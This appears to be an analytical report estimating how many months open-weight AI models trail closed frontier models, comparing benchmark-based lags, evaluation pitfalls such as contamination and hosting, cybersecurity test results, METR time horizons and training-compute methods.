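Together they account for about 8.5 of the 12 points but carry barely a third of the weight. Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the firm kept from version 4.3.

The Progress Index, launched the same day as version 5 of the Intelligence Index, puts models from different years on one continuous scale. Raschka chose it because Intelligence Index scores are not comparable across versions.

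Kimi's second place in October is largely compatible with its three-month lag in December. Few models better than Claude Fable 5.1 had come out in the 52 days before Kimi's launch, so a developer could be almost two months behind and still rank second. By 3 December, another six weeks had passed and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

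## Why the lag depends on which tests are used

The choice of tests can change a lag measured in months as much as it changed Kimi K3.1 Pro's score gap on the Intelligence Index. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April 2026, was about two, five or eight months behind, depending on who measured it.

DeepSeek's own figures implied the shortest lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran a different set of benchmarks and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On AISI's tests of narrow cybersecurity skills, V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old.

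### The scores behind the eight months

Two of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's five equally weighted fields are private or nearly so. One is PortBench, CAISI's program-rewriting test. The other is the "semi-private" part of a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, and a limited number of outside parties may have seen that part.

| Benchmark | Weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
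|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Three mathematics competitions, averaged | 20% | 96% | 94% | 98% |

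The six tests in the bottom four rows support DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6. V4 Pro averages 88 per cent on them, and Opus 4.6 87 per cent. On the three tests at the top, V4 Pro averages 41 per cent and Opus 4.6 56 per cent. Those three tests carry half the total weight, so they largely determine the result.

Giving the five fields equal weight makes V4 Pro look somewhat worse. In a plain average of the nine scores, it is 5 points below Opus 4.6 and 14 below GPT-5.5. With equal weighting, the differences are 8 and 20 points. The eight-month lag comes from a fitted ability scale rather than from averages, but the weighting lengthens it too. There is a good case for this weighting, since all three models score above 90 per cent on every mathematics competition. In a plain average, these tests would count for a third of the result even though they hardly distinguish the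 models.

Secrecy cannot be the whole reason for V4 Pro's low scores, because the cybersecurity test is not private. It consists of 285 hard exercises from a platform that Arizona State University developed. Like PortBench, these exercises require a model to work through many steps with software tools, and V4 Pro may be weaker at that kind of work.

A large score gap on one test also doesn't always mean a long lag. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro is 33 points behind GPT-5.5, but the closed model Gemini 3 Deep Think scored in the mid-forties in November 2025, five months before V4 Pro came out. The comparison is rough because evaluators run the test differently. CAISI measured 63 per cent for Opus 4.6, while the test's organisers measured about 69. Still, the comparison suggests that the eight-month lag comes from the whole combination of tests, not from ARC-AGI-2 alone.

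Random error matters much less than the choice of tests. V4 Pro's ability score of 800 has a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the frontier rose by about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, 28 points are about two weeks of progress, whereas DeepSeek's and the American government's estimates of the lag differ by six months.

### Public and private tests

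A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared lags on public and private tests. It used the threshold method and measured how long open-weight models took to match a closed model's score in about 110 cases. Eight of the benchmarks were private, including ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The nine public ones included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 on the public ones.

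The usual explanation is *contamination*, which means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. This can happen by accident when developers collect training data from papers and websites where people discuss benchmark questions.

Even a small leak of benchmark answers can make a long lag look much shorter. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's questions by its own ability, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of all the questions. It will get all of that fifth right and 60 per cent of the rest, for a score of 68 per cent. If the best score among closed models was rising by two points a month at that level, the extra eight points would make the lag look four months too short.

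Developers can also train a model for a public benchmark without using its questions, by building many practice tasks that closely resemble them. Cloutier and colleagues describe this as an easy way to raise a score. The model does get better at such tasks, but the improvement may not carry over to other work.

Closed developers can do all this too, so it shortens the measured lag only if the followers do it more or gain more from it. One way to check is to compare scores on an old exam with scores on a new one that the models could not have seen, such as the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly competition for school students. Artificial Analysis ran both on seven Chinese models and twelve Western ones. On the newer exam, the Chinese models lost 21 per cent of their earlier score on average, and the Western models lost 10 per cent. Human contestants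 did slightly better in 2025, so the new exam was probably no harder.

This is weak evidence. A difference of that size would turn up by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Individual models also varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only 2 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 60. Two other groups had run both exams on different models. In one group's results the Chinese models lost 19 per cent and the Western ones 16, and in the other's both lost about 11.

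Experience with real work points more clearly towards a longer lag. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own combination of benchmarks, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt at each. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

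Private tests might also understate the lag in ordinary work. Developers prefer to train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and those tasks are the easiest to turn into benchmarks, public or private. The large closed developers also have more business customers, and they learn from those customers' use which kinds of work their models still get wrong.

### Why private tests may exaggerate the lag

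Some of the longer lag on private tests may come from how evaluators run the models. To keep their questions secret, they often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and access the open-weight model through another company that promises not to store data. These companies sometimes run a model with small, hard-to-detect faults that lower its scores. Epoch AI uses outside hosts for FrontierMath, and so does METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks.

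This problem probably did not affect DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on PortBench, because CAISI ran the model itself, on cloud-based chips and with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It could have affected the British results, since AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model through poor *elicitation*, the work of finding the instructions, tools and settings with which it performs best. AISI did no special elicitation for open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. In its tests of longer tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple software for using tools and the same limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This makes the scores comparable, but a model that needs more tokens for each step will run out sooner and may fail a task it could have finished with a higher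 limit.

Some developers also have more access to private test questions than others. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath questions. Testing a closed model normally requires sending the questions to its developer's service, which has exposed the semi-private ARC-AGI questions. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending the questions to the developer. If closed developers gained anything from this access, their models reached each score earlier than they otherwise would have, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

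Another difficulty with the analysis of 17 benchmarks is that its public and private tests differ in more than secrecy. All three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, so open-weight models might be further behind on private tests because they are worse at reasoning. For four of the nine public benchmarks, no single evaluator ran all the models, and many scores came from developers, who tend to choose favourable settings. The analysts also had to judge which waits to count. They left most of those decisions to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and overruled it only to include more data.

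The difference between a lag of 4 to 6 months and one of 8 to 10 therefore probably reflects both some training to the test by the followers and some bias against them in the private tests, so it is not a clean measure of contamination. But for V4 Pro, faulty hosting is an unlikely explanation, and elicitation would have had to be poor to account for the whole 16-point difference from Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

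### Objections to the American evaluation

PortBench's tasks are not public, so nobody outside CAISI can check whether it is a fair test. When the evaluation came out in May 2026, the agency had not published a detailed description of the test or a full account of how it calculates lags, but it planned to release both.

People may also distrust a government's tests of its rival's technology. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which administers the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But it isn't obvious which result would suit the department, because a long lag makes the restrictions look effective and a short one supports the case for tightening them.

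The agency's main defence is that it chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also repeated DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond test and got the same result, which shows its copy of the model was working properly. And it published findings that favour DeepSeek. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics competitions, and on five of seven benchmarks it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model the agency judged most competitive on cost.

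These replies answer some of the objections. Choosing tests in advance rules out picking them by their results, but the original selection could still favor American models. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so reproducing that score does not show that the software for longer tasks worked equally well with every model. But DeepSeek has a commercial interest in appearing close to the frontier, and it chose the benchmarks in its report.

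The analysis of 17 benchmarks is a partly independent check. It found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests, using data mostly from evaluators outside government and none from PortBench. However, both results rely partly on ARC-AGI-2.

### Cybersecurity

Lags in cybersecurity depend on the length of the task. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. These ranged from tasks a technically minded beginner could manage to ones that normally require ten years of experience. At all four difficulty levels, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

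The institute's main test of long tasks is the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the frontier in cybersecurity. V4 Pro's lag on this exercise was therefore more than seven months, compared with five months on the narrow tasks.

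AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. The two ends of that range are GLM-5.2's lags on different tests, four months on narrow tasks and seven on the long exercise, and not a margin of error. V4 Pro's result on the long exercise falls outside the range.

Longer tasks can produce longer lags because small differences in reliability compound. A model with a 95 per cent chance of completing each step will complete 20 in a row 36 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent a step, it will succeed only 12 per cent of the time. The institute cannot tell whether the open-weight models got stuck because they lacked a particular skill or lost track of a long plan. It also treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer long exercises than narrow tasks.

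Either way, the lag has shortened. AISI's internal tests had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But AISI compared GLM-5.2 only with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. That left out Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April brought some of the largest improvements in cybersecurity that the institute had recorded. A lag measured against earlier models cannot show how long followers will need to match those two.

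Six months later they still had not done so, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This estimate, from 16 October 2026, uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index made up of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart give the scores:

| Model | Released | Cybersecurity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | by August 2026 | 160 |
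| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scores between the best closed models of March and April, which puts it six to seven months behind in mid-October. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests, so the ranking of models three points apart is uncertain.

The lag has not necessarily grown since the British tests in the summer, because the two estimates measure it to different end points. AISI measured to the open-weight model's release, whereas Barry measured to October. GLM-5.3 was available by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it, so its lag at release was at least about two months shorter than Barry's estimate. That puts it at four to five months at most, close to GLM-5.2's lag on the narrow tasks.

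UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark with 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 did not reach the benchmark's highest level on any task, while the best American models reached it on 20 tasks on average. In the 32-step exercise, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

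The joint assessment shows clear progress among open-weight models within about a month, since GLM-5.2 had probably been the strongest of them in cybersecurity when it came out, according to CAISI. It measures the distance to the frontier much less precisely. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the two institutes to a few tests, and the model's overall cybersecurity score comes from ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions refuse more requests, so the gap between what an ordinary user can do with Kimi K3 and with an American model may be smaller than the measured gap.

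Open-weight models are also improving but still behind on other tests of long tasks. In October, the security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 multi-stage scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

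### Spatial reasoning and long tasks

Open-weight models were also about seven months behind in a test of spatial reasoning that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The test uses 60 photographs of people's progress in assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, an average of about five percentage points a month. At that rate, a follower seven months behind would score around 44 per cent. The lag is longer than the four months Epoch AI found on its general index in May, but three pieces of furniture are a narrow basis for judging spatial ability as a whole.

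METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes 50 per cent of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and the tasks are mostly in software. METR put the November 2025 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 58 minutes. That is about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February of that year, so the lag is between eight and nine months. At an 80 per cent success rate, Kimi K2's horizon is only 15 minutes.

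Time horizons make it possible to express a lag in more concrete terms. They now double about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report. If that pace holds, the leader's horizon is 2^(lag ÷ 3.6) times as long as the follower's, with the lag in months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A follower's horizon would then be:

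| Lag | Leader's horizon as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 6 hours |
| 10 months | 6.9 | 4 hours |

A lag of seven months thus means a nearly fourfold difference in task length. The leader could do tasks that would take a skilled person more than three days, while the follower could do tasks that would take a little under one day. For a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, an estimated lag of two months would imply a task length of 18 hours, and an estimated lag of eight months would imply 6 hours.

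The same lag in months meant a smaller gap in capability when progress was slower. If horizons doubled every seven months, a leader ten months ahead would have 2.7 times the follower's horizon. After the doubling time fell to 3.6 months, the leader would have 3.8 times the follower's horizon even if the lag had shrunk to seven months. The gap in capability can therefore grow while the lag in months gets shorter.

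Fast progress also makes a lag less sensitive to errors in measuring the models. If an evaluator overestimates a follower's horizon by a factor of two, the lag comes out one doubling time too short. That error was seven months at the slower pace and is 3.6 months now.

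## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Between November 2024 and December 2026, published estimates of the open-weight lag fell from about a year to about three months. Much of that fall comes from changes in how the lag is measured.

| Estimate | Period | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | models since 2018 | benchmark scores and training compute | about 1 year |
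| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, average over score levels | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | ECI, average over days | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index, on one day | 3 months for the best model, 6 for the best American one |

For the 2024 estimate, Epoch AI analysed hundreds of models. Ben Cottier, who led the work, told Time that the best open model performed as well as closed models had about a year earlier. The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which matched the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

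The average lag fell to 3.5 months partly because Epoch AI began counting statistical ties as matches, so the drop does not mean that open-weight developers gained eight months in a year. The October 2025 average goes back to January 2023 and includes the time open-weight models took to match GPT-4, which was 14 months by this method. Shorter lags at higher scores also pulled the average down.

The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is also weak evidence of a change, because the earlier estimate is imprecise and the two averages use different methods. The score gap barely changed, from 7 ECI points in the first analysis (with an interval from 0 to 14) to 8 in the second.

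Raschka used the same method for the whole period from May 2024. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. These lags of two to six months show no clear trend.

### Llama 3.1 405B at 16 months and at 71 days

Epoch AI's 2024 account put Llama 3.1 405B 16 months behind closed models, and Raschka put it 71 days behind. Both counts end on 23 July 2024, when Meta published the weights, but they start from the releases of different closed models. The 16 months run from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Counting back 71 days gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

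Llama could be that close to GPT-4o because it was much better than GPT-4. Epoch AI ran all of these models on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 43% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 56% |
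| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | July 2024 | 51% |

Epoch AI's 2024 report described the lag as a window in which governments and laboratories can assess new abilities before they become openly available. That window lasted roughly 16 months for GPT-4's abilities and 71 days for those of GPT-4o, whose level Llama had reached.

Even 16 months may be slightly too long, since Epoch AI later counted DeepSeek-V2 as catching up with GPT-4 in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1.

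A third answer is that Llama 3.1 405B had no lag. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI rated the model on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, although Llama scored 128 on the ECI and Claude 130. By that rating, open-weight models were level with the frontier for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024.

### Changes in the lag since 2023

The lag shortened between 2023 and mid-2024. In July 2023, Meta's best open-weight model, Llama 2-70B, had an ECI of 113, while GPT-4 had already reached 126. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B was at or near the frontier.

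The measures differ more on what happened next. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The gap in Arena ratings also grew, from 5 points in February 2025 to 49 in March 2026.

The scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 data fit a widening in late 2025, followed by a partial recovery. In this table, the lag runs from the first closed model with a higher ECI to the open-weight model's release:

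| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |

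DeepSeek-V3.2 scored less than a point above a Qwen model that was four months older, so the lag grew by almost four months. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, so the stall in late 2025 is better established than the exact length of the lag.

For the rest of 2026, the measured lag depends on whose scores one uses. Artificial Analysis' scores give short lags, and Raschka's figures for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are based on them. On version 4.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a website with data from 17 June. These results all come from the same firm's tests, so they are not independent of one another.

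The ECI shows no such narrowing. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro passed its level, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind at its launch in October. Dborin's average lag over 18 benchmarks also stayed flat. The lag shortened mainly in coding, so coding may account for much of the short lags on Artificial Analysis' combined indexes.

Lambert (2026) wrote in February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, that a gap of about six months was "holding steady", and expected the best open models to stay six to nine months behind. Lambert had expected the gap to grow because the leading American laboratories can spend much more on computing power and data. Lambert helps build open models at Ai2 and so has little reason to exaggerate their lag.

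*How far behind is open-source AI?* also contains the one result that conflicts with a short lag around the start of 2025. Its longest lag is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which it matches with Claude 3 Opus. This is probably an artefact, because the index uses tests that are hard for 2026 models and, according to the site, older models score so low on them that their order is noisy. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, DeepSeek V3 scored more than five points above Claude 3 Opus and was about three and a half months behind the closed frontier.

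The evidence as a whole is consistent with a lag that fell sharply up to mid-2024 and has since ranged from about two to eight months. No trend since then holds across the measures.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded in August 2026 that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and used different benchmarks for each.

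The firm used a different set of benchmarks for each era because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near its maximum. The first era's tests included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises, while the current ones require web research or long software tasks. Within each era, the firm gave the best result on each test a score of 100, scaled the other results to it, and averaged the scores across tests.

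The catch-up time runs from the first leading closed model of an era to the first open-weight model that beats it:

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time | Average interval between frontier releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months | 120 days |
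| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

The 17 months assume a start in March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

Using different tests for each era avoids the problem that distorted DeepSeek V3's lag, but a trend drawn from three numbers depends heavily on each of them. On the Progress Index, the original DeepSeek-R1 had already matched o1-preview 130 days after o1-preview's release. Using that figure would make the sequence 17, 4 and 5 months, so the lag would have fallen once and then stayed about the same. The third number also depends on a judgement about which model started the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable model for agent work, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to beat GPT-5.2.

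Another reason for caution is that open-weight developers were still two or three releases behind. They caught up in fewer months, but the leaders were also releasing models much more often. The last column of the table divides each catch-up time by the interval between frontier releases, which gives 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third.

Cloutier and colleagues also describe the gap as cyclical, and this part of their account fits the other evidence better. A closed laboratory jumps ahead with a new approach, then other developers work out what it did and copy it. OpenAI's first reasoning models ended Llama's seven weeks at the frontier, and DeepSeek-R1 narrowed the gap again four months later.

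### How the lag depends on who publishes weights

The open-weight line on the graph includes only models whose developers chose to publish their weights. If one company stops publishing its weights, the measured lag can therefore grow even if developers' capabilities haven't changed.

Until 2024, much of the open-weight line depended on Meta. From July 2024, the analysis of 17 benchmarks gives almost the same lag for all open-weight models as for Chinese ones alone, but before that the Chinese-only lag was notably longer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2024 that the company could give its models away because selling access to them was not its business. In November, Time reported that Llama 4 could narrow the gap further if Meta released it openly. Meta did so in April 2025, but the larger of the two models it published, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.5 on the ECI. An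 updated DeepSeek V3 had reached 136.2 two weeks earlier, so Llama 4 did not move the open-weight line.

A year later Meta released a much stronger model, Muse Spark, but kept it closed. It came out on 8 April 2026 with an ECI of 155.1, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had passed 62 days earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the best open-weight model would have been about two months behind. Instead, the best one that month was Kimi K2.6, which was five months behind at release. Muse Spark's score is uncertain (151 to 164), but on the best estimates Meta's decision made the lag three months longer.

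Alibaba also became more selective about which weights it published, but this had much less effect on the lag. It published the weights of Qwen3-235B but offered Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, in spring 2026, only through its own service. Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower than the July version of Qwen3-235B, which was already public. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, a point above Kimi K2.5. Publishing it would not have changed the lag, because GPT-5 was the first closed model to pass either of them.

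Meta partly reversed its policy in the autumn. In early September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October, it released the weights of a different version (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Lambert (2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*) thinks this was probably the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta kept its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, closed.

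Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from the summer, so it did not shorten the overall open-weight lag. But it roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models. Without it and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been ahead of the best Western one.

Amazon advanced the American open-weight frontier again on 1 December with Ergo, its first internally developed open-weight model, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon (2026) published results that broadly fit Raschka's lag of 175 days. Ergo scored 65 per cent on a test that Amazon built from its own work and kept out of the training data, compared with 55 for GPT-5.5, which was then seven months old, 81 for GPT-6 Astra and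 85 for Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon left out closed models released between GPT-5.5 and the two higher-scoring models, such as Claude Fable 5, so the test cannot establish more precisely when closed models reached Ergo's score.

Ergo also beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on this test, 65 to 59, although it trails Kimi on the Progress Index. Amazon chose the tasks and may have trained Ergo for similar work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a public test, Ergo scored 21 per cent, Kimi 36 and GPT-6 Astra 68.

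Funding may determine which companies keep releasing open-weight models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will be the first to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of 2026, and that their models will show the effects three to nine months later. These laboratories could also respond by keeping their best models closed. If every Chinese developer had done so by 3 December, Ergo would have been the best open-weight model, and the lag on the Progress Index would have been 177 days instead of 93.

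## Training compute as a measure of a lead

A lag based on test scores depends on which tests the evaluator picks and how hard developers have trained for them. Training compute has neither problem, because it measures what went into a model. If the leader trains with ten times as many operations as the follower, an analyst can work out how long ago the leader used the follower's current amount. This lag in computing power reflects a lag in ability only if both companies use their computing power equally well.

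### Estimating a training run from outside

Developers of leading closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the group's database of models, prefers to count the operations when a model's size and the amount of training data are public:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token the model processes, each parameter is used in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If the model processes the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

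Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. SemiAnalysis lists its training data as more than 32 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 49 billion and by 32 trillion gives about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the estimate 33 times too high.

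Another method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs. OpenAI's image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. That is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 13.5 × 10^21 at 50 per cent, so a wrong guess about utilisation matters much less than not knowing how many chips a company used.

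If a model's size, data and hardware are all secret, Epoch AI can infer its compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then estimates how much compute a model with a given score would normally need. It used this method for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025. These estimates cannot be used to check whether compute predicts ability, because an unusually efficient model will look as if it had used more compute.

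Epoch AI labels each estimate by its uncertainty. The 90 per cent interval extends a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". The documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time, but the database lists GPT-4 as Likely.

### From a compute ratio to months

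Suppose the leader's training compute grows g-fold every year. L years ago, it was smaller than today's by a factor of g^L. If the leader now uses R times as much compute as the follower, it was at the follower's current level when g^L = R. Taking logarithms gives

L = ln R / ln g

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate (g = 5), a tenfold gap in training compute (R = 10) corresponds to a lag of 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold, which corresponds to a lag of 20 to 15 months.

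Errors in the compute estimates matter far more. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 changes the lag by 8 months, a factor of 10 changes it by 17 months, and a factor of 31 changes it by 26 months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 66 × 10^24 FLOP, an estimate it rates "Speculative", and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used 4.2 × 10^24, which it rates "Likely". The ratio is about 16, which puts Kimi 21 months behind. But if the two errors are independent, the 90 per cent interval runs from Kimi being ten months ahead to its being more than four years behind.

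### Effective compute and the follower's algorithms

Developers also find better algorithms and better data, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples every year while training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. For R = 10, the lag is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

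The 17-month and 10-month lags differ because they rest on different assumptions about the follower's algorithms. Let S be the efficiency of the leader's algorithms divided by that of the follower's, and let a be the yearly gain in efficiency. The general formula is

L = ln(R × S) / ln(g × a)

With R = 10 and g = 5, it gives:

| The follower's algorithms | Lag if efficiency triples yearly | Lag if it grows tenfold yearly |
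|---|---|---|
| As far behind as its compute | 17 months | 17 months |
| As good as the leader's today | 10 months | 7 months |
| Twice as efficient as the leader's today | 7 months | 5 months |

In the first row, the follower has both the compute and the algorithms that the leader had 17 months ago, so the speed of algorithmic progress makes no difference. In the second row, the follower is behind only in compute. It can make up for some of that gap with algorithms that the leader did not have when it last trained with so little compute.

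The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about threefold a year, using the falling prices of open-weight models and subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. At Epoch's latest rates, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, so a tenfold compute ratio corresponds to a lag of about seven months if the follower's algorithms are as good as the leader's. Varying only the rate of algorithmic progress across its 80 per cent range gives lags from 5 to 12 months.

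Followers may also improve faster than these averages suggest, because they are repeating something that already works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. If that requirement fell 60-fold a year, a follower could repeat the leader's result with a tenth of the compute after about seven months, compared with 25 months if it fell threefold a year.

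Most estimates of algorithmic progress treat all laboratories as equally efficient at any given time, which Epoch AI points out is false. This is a serious weakness because S is supposed to measure the differences in efficiency between laboratories.

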